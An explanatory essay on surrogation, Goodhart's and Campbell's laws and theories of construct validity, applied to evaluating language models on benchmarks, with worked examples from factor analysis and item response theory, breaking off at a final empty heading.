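# Measuring a hidden quantity by its proxies, and Goodhart's law in AI evaluation

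## Hidden quantities, their proxies and Goodhart's law

A latent quantity is one that nobody observes directly and that people infer from things they can observe. Intelligence is the traditional example, and a language model's mathematical reasoning is a newer one. Suppose a developer gives a model 500 competition problems, finds that it answers 450 correctly, and publishes a score of 90% with the claim that the model "reasons mathematically". This claim is about whatever in the model produced those answers and would produce its answers to other problems, but the developer has observed only the 500 answers.

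The 500 problems and the rule for marking them make up a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. Each problem is an item. The score is an indicator, an observed result that someone uses as evidence of a latent quantity. It becomes a proxy once it stands in for the latent quantity in a claim or a decision, for example when a school buys the model because it scored 90%. "Mathematical reasoning" is the construct, the latent quantity as a theory describes it, though people still dispute what sort of thing a construct is. Two people can accept the same score and disagree about what it is evidence of, for example if one counts the correct use of a familiar method as reasoning and the other requires the model to find a method that is new to it. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure reflects the construct that its users say it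 measures.

Capability is what a model can do, as distinct from what it does on a given test. A score can understate capability, for example when the grading program rejects a correct answer because of its format, or overstate it, for example when the model reproduces solutions from its training text.

The developer's claim can go wrong in two ways. First, a reader may treat the 90% score as if it were mathematical reasoning itself. This mistake is called surrogation, and it can happen without anyone tampering with the test. Second, the developer may have spent months raising the score while improving the model's ability much less. This is the Goodhart effect, and it can happen even to people who never confused the score with the ability.

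### Surrogation

The standard illustration is a manager who has to improve customer satisfaction. The manager sends out a survey, tracks the average score each quarter, and comes to believe that the score is customer satisfaction. Even if the survey is well designed and the customers are honest, the manager can no longer ask whether satisfaction might have changed in a way that the survey misses.

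The term "surrogation" comes from research on management accounting. Firms translate an abstract strategy into performance measures, and Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) noted in *Lost in Translation* that managers may then "act as though the measures were the construct of interest". Their explanation drew on attribute substitution, an idea from the psychology of judgment in which a person faced with a hard question answers an easier one without noticing the switch. They predicted that surrogation would be most common among managers paid on a single measure of a strategic construct, and less common among those paid on several. Their two experiments supported both predictions.

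The experiments give some reason to doubt that managers chase a measure only for the bonus tied to it. The tendency persisted when the experimenters removed the incentive, and also when they changed it so that maximising the measure meant giving up money. In later work, Paul Black, Thomas Meservy, William Tayler and Jeffrey Williams found that merely supplying a measure could be enough to cause surrogation, even when they told managers that it counted no more than other measures towards pay. So incentives strengthen surrogation but aren't necessary for it. These experiments were on business decisions, so expecting the same of people who read tables of benchmark scores is an extrapolation, though not a wild one.

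### Goodhart's remark and Campbell's laws

The Goodhart effect is the weakening of the link between a proxy and its quantity when people select on the proxy, train on it or game it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist and former Chief Adviser to the Bank of England. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly. Many of them instead used a monetary aggregate, the total of certain kinds of money such as cash and bank deposits, as an intermediate target. Each country tended to pick the aggregate whose relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation, had been the most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down.

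According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the episode reposted by a blog on central banking, some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and the other disturbances of 1973–74. But Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme in the aggregates that the central banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he therefore offered "Goodhart's Law": any statistical regularity that an observer finds "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

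In the same account, Goodhart calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Chance could also explain what he observed. If a central bank picks the aggregate with the best record out of several, part of that record is probably luck, so its performance is likely to decline more than its rivals' even if nobody reacts to the target. There is still a plausible way that a target could change behaviour. McIntyre (2000) reproduces an explanation from a reference book that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets, which lets business move into forms that the official total leaves out. Goodhart added that authorities who set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation.

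Goodhart's law concerns relationships that were genuine but depended heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. A spurious correlation that later disappears is not an instance of the law, as Steele (1999) points out in *What is Goodhart's Law?* Similarly, even good evidence that a benchmark was valid last year may not apply to models built differently since then.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from the evaluation of social programmes. He presented a version of his paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (December 1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. The paper states two laws, which people now call "Campbell's law". The first is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator itself. The second is that the same use makes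 the indicator more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Pressure to raise police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes that a department solves, can corrupt both the statistic and the administration of justice. Some departments under this pressure failed to record complaints, or waited to record them until they had solved the case. Campbell also cites Skolnick's research on policing, in which burglars received lighter sentences the more unsolved burglaries they confessed to, including some that Skolnick believed they had not committed. Similarly, several Soviet production indices were useful summaries of a factory's output until planners made them targets. A nail factory with a target set by weight then made the largest nails, and one with a target set by number made the smallest.

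Campbell's passage on achievement tests is the closest to the case of the language model. In Texarkana, private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, for a fee that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors were found to be teaching the answers to specific items on the final test. When challenged, they replied that everyone had agreed to define the goal as better scores on that test. Most people thought teaching the answers was scandalous, but Campbell said people were still debating whether contractors could tutor pupils on similar items from other tests. He thought that achievement tests may be valuable indicators of general school achievement "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", but that they lose this value once the scores become the goal of the teaching.

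Campbell conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* that Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's, and Manheim (2020) treats the two discoveries as independent in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*.

The wording of Goodhart's law that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audit in British universities (Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*). She cited Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, a chapter on the history of accountability that opened by giving the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree, which becomes a poorer way of telling students apart the more everyone expects to get one.

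Later versions of the law make a stronger claim than Goodhart did. He wrote of a tendency to collapse under pressure for control, and Goodhart (2006) still used those words in an article on European monetary policy. In Hoskin's version, every measure used as a target goes bad. Some later definitions leave out the pressure. FORRT's open scholarship glossary entry, *Goodhart’s Law*, defines the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, and McIntyre compares it to the disturbance of a quantum system by measurement. One of Campbell's examples is evidence against that reading. In Chicago, officials guarded the vote count with elaborate precautions and the census with few, yet people distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census, and Campbell thought they were right. Both were measurements, but only the vote count had come under sustained pressure, because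 votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until recently.

### How the two errors differ, and where reification fits

Either error can occur alone. The manager with an honest survey has surrogated, but the survey is as good a measure as before. The central bankers of the 1970s knew that a monetary aggregate was not inflation, and the relationship between the two still broke down. The remedies also differ. A developer who suspects that a model has learned the answers to a benchmark can write new problems, and the new score may track the ability again for a while. New problems don't help a reader who thinks the score is the ability, because that reader will think the same of the new score.

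The errors often occur together. The Texarkana contractors taught to the test and then argued that the test result was the goal. In a 2019 experiment, Jeremiah Bentley found that the first error can lead to the second. People paid on a single measure distorted their decisions to favour it, and this distortion led them to change their beliefs about how strongly the measure drove the real outcome, possibly to avoid the discomfort of acting against what they believed. If this holds more widely, staff who game a metric will tend to come to believe in it over time, so asking them whether they believe in it will be a poor way to detect gaming.

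Reification, a third idea that people often bring into the same discussions, means treating an abstraction as if it were a concrete thing. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called it the fallacy of misplaced concreteness, and the biologist Stephen Jay Gould made it central to his attack on intelligence testing. Gould argued that the existence of an intelligence quotient does not show that there is a single thing in the head that the number measures. For the language model, reification would be the step from "this model solves many kinds of mathematical problem" to "this model contains a faculty of mathematical reasoning and has a certain amount of it".

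Reification is an error about the construct, whereas surrogation is an error about the relation between the construct and its measure. A psychologist who believes that intelligence is a real substance in the brain, and that every existing test measures it badly, may be reifying but is not surrogating. The Texarkana contractors were in the opposite position, since on their argument nothing lay behind the score. The Goodhart effect does not require anyone to hold a false belief. Speaking of an unobserved quantity is not in itself reification. Physicists speak of gravitational fields, which nobody observes directly, so a charge of reification needs an argument that speaking of the construct in question in the same way is unjustified.

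### When nobody can look at the quantity

In several of the cases above, someone could check the proxy against the thing it stood for. An inspector can visit the nail factory and see that the nails are too big. Statisticians compiled figures for incomes and prices separately from the monetary aggregates, so Goodhart could see the monetary targets fail. Those figures have faults, but a bank did not change the price of bread by devising a new kind of deposit.

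Mathematical reasoning offers no such check. If a developer doubts the 90%, the only recourse is to more indicators: a second benchmark, a set of fresh problems, a mathematician's opinion of the model's proofs. A little algebra shows what this costs. Let *Q* be the model's ability, on some scale that two benchmarks share, and let the two scores be

*S*₁ = *Q* + *E*₁ and *S*₂ = *Q* + *E*₂,

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the amounts by which each score misses the ability. If someone could observe *Q*, subtracting it from *S*₁ would give the error of the first benchmark. Without *Q*, the most that anyone can compute is

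*S*₁ − *S*₂ = *E*₁ − *E*₂,

and *Q* has dropped out. Suppose the first score is 90 and the second 70. Training on the first benchmark's problems may have inflated its score by 20 points. Or the second benchmark may have faulty marking that costs every model 20 points, or each may be off by 10 in opposite directions. It may also be that the equations are wrong to use one *Q* for both, because the two sets of problems call on different abilities. The gap alone cannot decide between these.

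Agreement between two benchmarks is also weak evidence that their scores are accurate. If the same training practice has inflated both scores by 15 points, the inflation creates no gap between them, and each score appears to support the other.

Scientific reputation is latent in the same way, and the *h*-index is one proxy for it. A scientist has an *h*-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Vladlen Koltun and David Hafner reported in 2021 that the index's correlation with scientific awards had fallen since its use became widespread, and concluded that it was no longer an effective correlate of reputation. Their conclusion is reasonable, but awards are also a proxy for reputation, and the correlation could also have fallen because award committees changed their habits. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence about how scientists gain citations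 and awards, such as a record of scientists trading citations or of committees rewriting their criteria.

Campbell favoured using several imperfect indicators at once, though he noted that an earlier writer on performance measures doubted this would help. The algebra suggests that several indicators can expose a failure if their errors have different causes, so that inflating one doesn't inflate the others. Four benchmarks that draw on the same public problems, or that a developer consults together when deciding which version of a model to release, provide much less of a check than four independent ones would.

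## What gives an unobserved quantity its meaning

The equations for the two benchmarks used the model's ability, *Q*, without defining it. Since nobody can observe *Q*, something other than observation has to determine what *Q* refers to and whether the second benchmark measures the same *Q* as the first. Physicists, psychologists and philosophers have proposed four main answers since the 1920s. The choice between them matters for surrogation, because people can mistake a measure for a quantity only if the two are different, and the oldest answer treats them as the same thing.

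### The measuring procedure

The American physicist Percy Bridgman gave that answer in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), writing that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) uses this sentence to define the view. In psychology, operationalism implies that "intelligence" means the operations an examiner performs to get a score on a particular test.

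For an operationalist, surrogation is impossible. If "mathematical reasoning" means giving a model these 500 problems and marking the answers, a reader who treats a score of 90% as the reasoning itself has made no mistake. The Texarkana contractors came close to this position when they defended teaching the answers. An operationalist can't describe the Goodhart effect either, because anything that raises the score raises the quantity. An operationalist can, however, object to using the same word for a new procedure. If a developer's model scores 90% on one set of problems and the developer claims that it will "reason" equally well on another set, that claim is, strictly speaking, about a different quantity.

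This strictness makes the view hard to accept. *Validity and Truth*, by the Amsterdam psychologists Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, called it "the price of operationalism" that each distinct test defines a distinct construct. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), by the same psychologists, gives the example of a test with three items, *a*, *b* and *c*. Giving someone *a* and *b* is a different procedure from giving them *b* and *c*, so it measures a different quantity, and nobody can even ask whether all three items measure one thing. Adaptive tests, which put different questions to different people and report the results on one scale, would make no sense. Likewise, if the maintainers of a benchmark removed ten faulty problems, they would be measuring a new quantity, not measuring the old one better.

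An operationalist can reply that two procedures count as one if their results agree. Some psychologists in the 1950s proposed that if a new test predicts scores on an established one, it can be credited with predicting whatever the established test predicts. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) answered that this is safe only if the two tests correlate so highly that neither has any reliable variation of its own. Agreement can also be a coincidence, as when a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure round the belly both read 37. *Operationism again*, a commentary on Bridgman, argues that agreement between two operations means no more than this unless an underlying concept connects them. It anticipates the defence that Bridgman never meant the equation of concept and operations so literally, and he did soon retreat from his most extreme statement. But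 an operationalist who gives up the literal reading needs something besides the operations to make two of them measurements of the same thing.

### A place in a network of laws

When American psychologists were drawing up standards for published tests, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl faced the problem that many personality tests had no accepted criterion to check scores against. Defining the construct a test was meant to measure by a procedure didn't help. An experimenter can define hunger as the number of hours since an animal last ate, but a theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues will reject that definition because it ignores how much energy the animal has used.

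They proposed that saying scientifically what something is means setting out the laws in which it occurs. They called the whole system of laws a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. A law in the network may connect two observable things, a construct and something observable, or two constructs, and it may hold only statistically. At least some of the laws that mention a construct must involve observations. The network defines the construct implicitly, and psychologists learn more about it by adding laws or making the existing ones more definite.

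Cronbach and Meehl invent a test that may measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. Anxiety would explain that, but so would academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each person is, 0.55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They have almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, which counts against ambition as the explanation. Cronbach and Meehl would now be fairly confident that the test measures anxiety proneness, provided that the current theory of anxiety can accommodate the positive correlations and did not predict any of the missing ones.

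On this account, the score and the construct occupy different places in the network, and someone who confuses them treats one of the construct's connections as if it were all of them. A school that buys the model with the 90% score may expect everything it associates with mathematical reasoning, such as sound proofs and the ability to spot badly posed questions, when nobody has checked whether high scores go with any of these. We can also describe the Goodhart effect in these terms. Cronbach and Meehl recall a distinction between coaching that improves a pupil's intellectual work at school and coaching that improves only test-taking. If the second kind of coaching raises a test's scores, their connection with schoolwork weakens, and the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

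Any single connection that helps give an unobserved quantity its meaning can be revised. Psychologists first valued the Binet intelligence scale because its results tended to agree with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, a psychologist would look for what had distorted the teachers' judgement or held back the child's work.

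Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, attacks this account most directly. Suppose that in the network, intelligence goes with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour, and that an IQ test correlates 0.5 with a knowledge test and −0.4 with months spent in prison. Many attributes other than intelligence would fit these relationships equally well. Physics may have networks tight enough to single out one quantity, but Borsboom thinks psychology has only "nomological sketchwork". Cronbach and Meehl had admitted that psychologists would not know precisely what anxiety is until they knew all the laws involving it. Borsboom thinks this understates the problem, because several quite different attributes can satisfy the same definition.

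The network also doesn't show whether a prediction failed because of a bad test, a wrong theory, or a poor experiment. Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged that altering the network to fit the result amounts to redefining the construct, and they required new data before anyone published the altered version. This requirement guards against after-the-fact excuses, but it doesn't identify which part to alter.

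It isn't clear that Cronbach and Meehl meant the network alone to give a construct its meaning. Their paper defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", which sounds like a real feature of a person rather than a position in a theory. Borsboom notes that early readers interpreted the paper in two incompatible ways. If the attribute is real, the correlations are evidence about it but don't define it.

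### A cause of the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. On their account, evidence can persuade people that a test is valid, but whether it is valid depends only on these two conditions.

The thesis defends the causal condition with cases of correlation without measurement and measurement without correlation. The loudness of thunder and the intensity of the lightning may correlate perfectly, since both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge. Someone who measures the thunder can therefore predict the lightning, but they have not measured it. Similarly, height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, but bathroom scales do not measure height. Conversely, if a set of rods are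 all the same length, a metre stick measures each one correctly, but its readings do not correlate with length within that set because neither varies.

On this account, surrogation is mistaking an effect for its cause. The account also explains how an estimate can be wrong. A psychologist who concludes from test scores that John is more intelligent than Jane can be wrong only if there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent. Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2003 that the usual statistical models of test scores, which estimate a person's position on a latent quantity and the likely error in that estimate, make little sense without such a fact.

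The definition handles the Goodhart effect less well. It allows scores to have causes other than the attribute, and leaked answers are one such cause. Borsboom objects to the correlational view because it makes validity a matter of degree. But without degrees, a benchmark seems to remain valid for reasoning as long as some of the differences between models come from reasoning, even if most come from leaked answers. To say that the benchmark has got worse, one has to ask how much of the variation is due to the attribute, which is what Cronbach and Meehl wanted to estimate. In one of their examples, a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which their definition of creativity excludes. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant. A correlation of 0.60 with a relevant laboratory task suggests, more tentatively, that at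 least 36% is relevant. The share due to creativity then lies between 36% and 84%.

In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) reports Naftali Weinberger's 2015 objection that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within each individual. Borsboom and colleagues had denied this in their 2003 paper. Suppose Einstein takes an intelligence test. In the standard model his intelligence is a constant, so it cannot vary along with his answers. They argue that saying he would have scored lower had he been less intelligent only means that a less intelligent person would have scored lower. Height is different, because Einstein could put on platform shoes and reach a higher shelf, just as a taller man could. They therefore claim only that differences in intelligence between people cause differences between their scores.

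That claim is easier to defend, but it explains only why Einstein outscored John, not how Einstein arrived at his answers. The 2003 paper also concedes that psychologists usually can't identify a latent variable apart from its indicators, so the causal explanation risks being circular. Language models may be a better case for the account than people are, because a developer can retrain one model and test it again to see whether the changes within that model resemble the differences between models.

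### What the evidence entitles someone to conclude

In 1989 the American psychologist Samuel Messick instead defined validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support people's inferences from test scores and the actions they base on them. Cronbach and Meehl had already remarked that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Michael Kane later developed Messick's definition into a method in which the tester writes out the argument from the score to the conclusion and checks each step. By 1999, the American standards for educational and psychological testing reflected a similar view.

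The same score can then support one conclusion but not another. The 90% may be good evidence that the model would solve most other competition problems of the same kind. To claim that it could help a mathematician with research, we would need evidence about problems that take weeks and have no answer key. To decide whether to let it mark examinations, we would need evidence about how it handles wrong answers, and perhaps about how its marking affects the pupils.

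On this account, surrogation is skipping steps, as when a reader goes from "90% on these problems" to "reasons mathematically" without noticing that the inference needs support. This is the most useful of the four descriptions for correcting the mistake, because it identifies the missing evidence. The Goodhart effect occurs when a step that used to be sound no longer is. But Messick and Kane were concerned with whether a conclusion has adequate support, and one can accept their view without any opinion on what would make the conclusion true.

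Borsboom's objection uses a joke test with a single question, which asks the person to write down a number between 70 and 130. He interprets the results as measuring no psychological attribute, and supports this with studies showing that the numbers do not correlate with height, IQ or extraversion. This interpretation is valid even though the test isn't, so the two sorts of validity must be different. A defender might reply that only interpretations of the form "this test measures that attribute" count. Borsboom answers that such an interpretation is valid exactly when it is true, so validity again depends on a real attribute. He accepts weighing evidence, which he calls validation, but reserves "validity" for what the evidence is about. Much of the disagreement is therefore over the word "validity". A tester who follows Kane and one who follows Borsboom could run the same studies and differ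 only in how they described the studies' purpose.

Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues applied this approach to AI in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025). They start from the claim someone wants to make and work back to the evidence it needs. The claim may concern a criterion, something people can measure directly, such as accuracy on a certain kind of exam question, or a construct, such as reasoning. They sort the evidence by the kinds of validity that psychologists distinguish: whether the items cover the subject, whether the scores predict an outcome that matters, whether they relate to other measures as expected for the construct, whether they hold up in new settings, and what follows from using them.

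One of their examples resembles the case of the developer with the 500 problems. A result on a mathematics benchmark might show that a model can solve the problems on mathematics tests, or it might show a broader ability to reason. For the narrow claim, it may be enough to check that the benchmark's problems are representative of such tests and that the model hasn't seen them before. The broad claim needs results from tasks that require reasoning but don't look like mathematics tests, and some sign that the score doesn't merely reflect fluency or recall. A developer who has evidence only for the narrow claim can still publish the 90% score alongside that claim.

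### Freiesleben's case for the network

Timo Freiesleben, a philosopher of science in Munich, argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (March 2026) that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. He thinks the causal account asks for too much, since it is unclear to him what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute rather than behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. He considers three replies that a defender of the causal account could make. The defender could point to mechanisms inside the model, but researchers have mostly found these for narrow behaviours such as addition. The defender could reserve talk of capabilities for humans, but people would then lose a useful way to describe and predict what models do. Or the defender could identify the capability with the behaviour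 itself. But a model's behaviour on one task does not cause its behaviour on another, so this reply leaves only a set of statistical associations, much like Cronbach and Meehl's network.

Freiesleben complains that Messick and Kane offer little help in working out what a construct is. Their notion of validity also covers so much, including the ethics of using a score, that it is hard to say where anyone establishes it. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network, and Freiesleben notes that Salaudeen and colleagues built one into their framework.

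He proposes that researchers draw up the network before they write any benchmarks. For reasoning, he would begin with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human cognitive abilities. It places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism, and check that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task. The reasoning score would be a weighted average of the task scores. They would then score all the models on a leaderboard and look for the expected pattern. In his example, reasoning should rise with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. If the pattern does not appear, he would suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature,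 and revise the network only later.

He also answers Borsboom's complaint about loose networks. Psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, but it is easy to run one more benchmark on the same models, so networks for language models could become much denser than any in psychology.

Part of the case against the causal account applies only to a stronger claim than Borsboom made. Freiesleben looks for reasoning as a component inside a model, but Borsboom claimed only that differences in the attribute cause differences in scores. The attribute must still exist, and Freiesleben is right that behaviour alone is weak evidence that it does. But a researcher who says that one model outscored another because it reasons better is making a causal claim about a difference, and would have to withdraw it if the real reason was that only the higher-scoring model had seen the answers.

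### What or where

Even a dense network of correlations can fail to distinguish two quantities. A leaderboard might include fifty models of very different sizes and a reasoning benchmark whose answers have leaked onto the web. The larger models recall more of the leaked answers, and they also do better on working-memory tasks, because larger models do better on most things. Scores on the leaked benchmark therefore rise with working-memory scores, as the theory of human abilities predicts, and the benchmark passes the check. Testing for independence from emotional intelligence doesn't help, because the larger models probably score higher on that too, so a sound reasoning benchmark would fail the test along with the leaked one. Borsboom's rods illustrate the reverse problem, that a good benchmark may not correlate with anything among models of nearly equal ability.

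Freiesleben anticipates the objection that correlations are not enough. He replies that a causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so a match with the network is at least necessary. If there is no such structure, he argues, the match still gives "partial justification" for describing models in the vocabulary of human psychology. The first half of this reply is mostly right, though Cronbach and Meehl point out that two tests of one construct may hardly correlate if a second attribute raises the score on one and lowers it on the other. In the second half, he concedes that the match could be perfect even when there is no attribute for the benchmark to measure. So researchers can use a network made only of correlations to learn which models have high scores and what else those models do well, but not what the quantity is.

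*Measuring the menu, not the food* raises the related worry that some findings in psychology are probably true simply because their terms are related in meaning. Freiesleben suggests that researchers could extract some of the relations in a network from language models' numerical representations of word meanings. A network built this way might record how people use the words "reasoning" and "memory" instead of how the two abilities are related.

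Cronbach and Meehl's network includes experiments that change the test-taker or the conditions, as well as correlations. After brain surgery, patients did worse on a maze test but no worse on ordinary verbal tests, and the maze's inventor argued from this that his test was the better measure of the ability to plan. Cronbach and Meehl also recommend watching people work, since a low mathematics score means something different if most of the errors come from misreading the question. A researcher can also experiment on the leaked benchmark by rewriting the problems so that recalled answers no longer help. If the reasoning scores fall and the working-memory scores do not, the experiment has separated two quantities that the correlations across fifty models did not.

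Freiesleben's conclusion is therefore easier to defend if the network includes experiments of this kind. But a network that contains predictions about the effects of interventions already contains causal claims, so his position then differs little from Borsboom's.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents* (2025), the AI alignment theorists John Wentworth and David Lorell approach the question with a formal result in probability theory. They imagine two observers who make the same predictions about everything they can both see, but who each explain the observations with unobserved quantities of their own choosing. They ask when one observer's unobserved quantity must be recoverable from the other's, whatever the other has chosen.

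Suppose a die is either fair or loaded so that it lands on six half the time, and someone throws it in two batches of 100. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the results of the two batches, and let *L* be whether the die is fair or loaded. *L* is a natural latent over the two batches if it meets two conditions.

The first is mediation, which requires that once *L* is known, either batch gives no further information about the other:

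P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *L*) = P(*X*₁ | *L*) × P(*X*₂ | *L*).

The die meets this condition exactly. Rolling 52 sixes in the first batch gives someone who doesn't know which die it is a reason to expect many in the second, but adds no reason for someone who already knows the die is loaded.

The second is redundancy, which requires that either batch alone is enough to determine *L*:

*L* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

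The die very nearly meets this condition. A fair die gives about 17 sixes in 100 throws and the loaded one gives about 50, so if we classify a die as loaded when it gives 33 or more sixes, we will be wrong less than once in a thousand batches. With only one throw in each batch, mediation would still hold but redundancy would fail, because a single six is weak evidence that the die is loaded.

Now suppose a second observer, who has never thought of dice as fair or loaded, explains the throws by *M*, the weight of lead hidden in the die, and *M* also satisfies mediation. The theorem guarantees that *L* is a function of *M*, so anyone who knows the weight of the lead can work out whether the die counts as loaded. The proof is short if redundancy holds exactly. Fix a value of *M*, and let *p* be the probability that the die is loaded given that value. The verdicts from the two batches always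 agree, so the probability that both are "loaded" is *p*. But the batches are independent given *M*, so this probability is also *p* × *p*. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so *p* is 0 or 1 and *M* determines *L*. The same argument works for any *M* that satisfies mediation.

If *M* also satisfies redundancy, the same argument applies in reverse, so each quantity is a function of the other and the two observers have the same quantity under different names. The result still holds approximately when the conditions have small errors, because the uncertainty about *L* that remains once *M* is known, in bits, is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell also show that, without further assumptions, no more general conditions would guarantee a translation.

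This partly answers Borsboom's complaint that too many attributes fit the same description. Many quantities may satisfy mediation, including the weight of the lead together with the colour of the die, but all those that satisfy both conditions carry the same information. Whether any quantity satisfies both depends on which observations people have collected and how they have divided them up. The theorem also applies only to observers who already agree in their predictions.

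Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ now be a model's results on two large sets of algebra problems, and let *L* be whether the model can do school algebra. Surrogation means treating *X*₁ as if it were *L*, and it does little harm while either set reveals *L*. If some developers train their models on the answers to the first set, *X*₁ stops revealing *L* and redundancy fails. Researchers can discover this by comparing results on the two sets. If the developers train on the answers to both sets, the results agree again. Both conditions may then hold for a different quantity: whether a model can do algebra or has seen the answers. Two observers with only these results could translate perfectly between their accounts of that quantity, and both might call it the ability to do algebra.

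## How scores become an estimate, and what a good fit leaves open

Most testers want to know how much of an ability, such as school algebra, a model or a person has, not just whether they have it. Nobody can observe that amount, so testers estimate it by writing equations that connect it to scores and checking whether real scores fit. Psychologists worked out most of these equations for human tests. A tester can use them to learn things from several scores together that no single score could reveal. But very different causes can produce scores that fit the same equations equally well.

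### The factor model

The English psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the oldest of these models in 1904, to explain why pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. In modern notation it is

*x* = *Lf* + *e*.

Here *x* is the list of one test-taker's scores, each measured from the average. The list *f* contains the common factors, latent variables that the statistician introduces to explain why the scores rise and fall together. *L* is a table with a row for each test and a column for each factor. Each entry, called a loading, is the strength with which that test depends on that factor. The list *e* contains the part of each score that the common factors don't explain. *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences* (Bollen, 2002) divides this remainder into a systematic part specific to one test, such as a knack for its format, and random error, such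 as a lucky guess.

With three tests and one factor, the model might be

*x*₁ = 0.8*f* + *e*₁
*x*₂ = 0.7*f* + *e*₂
*x*₃ = 0.6*f* + *e*₃.

Suppose the scores and the factor all have a variance of 1, and the remainders are unrelated to the factor and to one another. The first two tests then share only *f*, so their correlation is the product of their loadings, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Likewise, the first and third tests correlate at 0.48, and the second and third at 0.42.

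A researcher sees only the correlations and has to work back to the loadings. Multiplying 0.56 by 0.48 includes the first loading twice and the other two once each, and dividing by 0.42 removes the other two:

√(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = √0.64 = 0.8.

So the researcher has found that the factor, which nobody has observed, accounts for 64% of the variance in the first test's scores.

Three tests can't show that the model is right, because there are three correlations and three loadings to choose, and most sets of positive correlations will give an answer. A fourth test provides a real check. If its loading is 0.5, it correlates with the others at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and the model requires three products to be equal:

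0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168.

If the third and fourth tests shared some leaked problems, they might correlate at 0.50 instead of 0.30. The first product would then be 0.28, and the researcher would have to reject the model or add another factor for those two tests. Spearman relied on this kind of check.

The model assumes local independence, meaning that once the factor is known, one score gives no further information about another. Local independence is an older name for the mediation condition for natural latents. Some statisticians define a latent variable by it, but Bollen thinks this is too strict. In a questionnaire on morale and belonging, each answer may influence the next, and morale would then not count as a latent variable under that definition. He prefers to call a variable latent if the sample contains no values of it for at least some cases.

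### Item response theory

A single item usually gives only a right or wrong answer, so a straight-line equation suits it badly. Item response theory is a family of models that instead give the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. The two-parameter version is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the ability, *b* is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A test-taker with an ability of 1 who attempts an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5 has a chance of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. If the difficulty is 2, the chance falls to 18%.

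An item's discrimination corresponds to its loading in the factor model. We can model each answer as correct when a hidden continuous response to the item passes a threshold. The less this response depends on ability, the lower the item's discrimination.

A statistician estimates the abilities by finding the values of *θ*, *a* and *b* that best fit the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. In this model, a correct answer counts towards the estimate in proportion to the item's discrimination, so two language models that both solve 450 of the 500 problems can get different estimates. Because difficulty and ability are on the same scale, the tester can also compare people who answered different items, as in adaptive testing.

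In *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, Borsboom (2006) complained that psychologists rarely use such models. They usually add up the item scores and analyse the total as though it were the attribute, which is a statistical form of surrogation. For example, totals rank people along a single line by definition, so psychologists may assume that the attribute does too, even though people might fall into a few distinct classes or differ in several ways at once.

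### Reliability, convergent validity and discriminant validity

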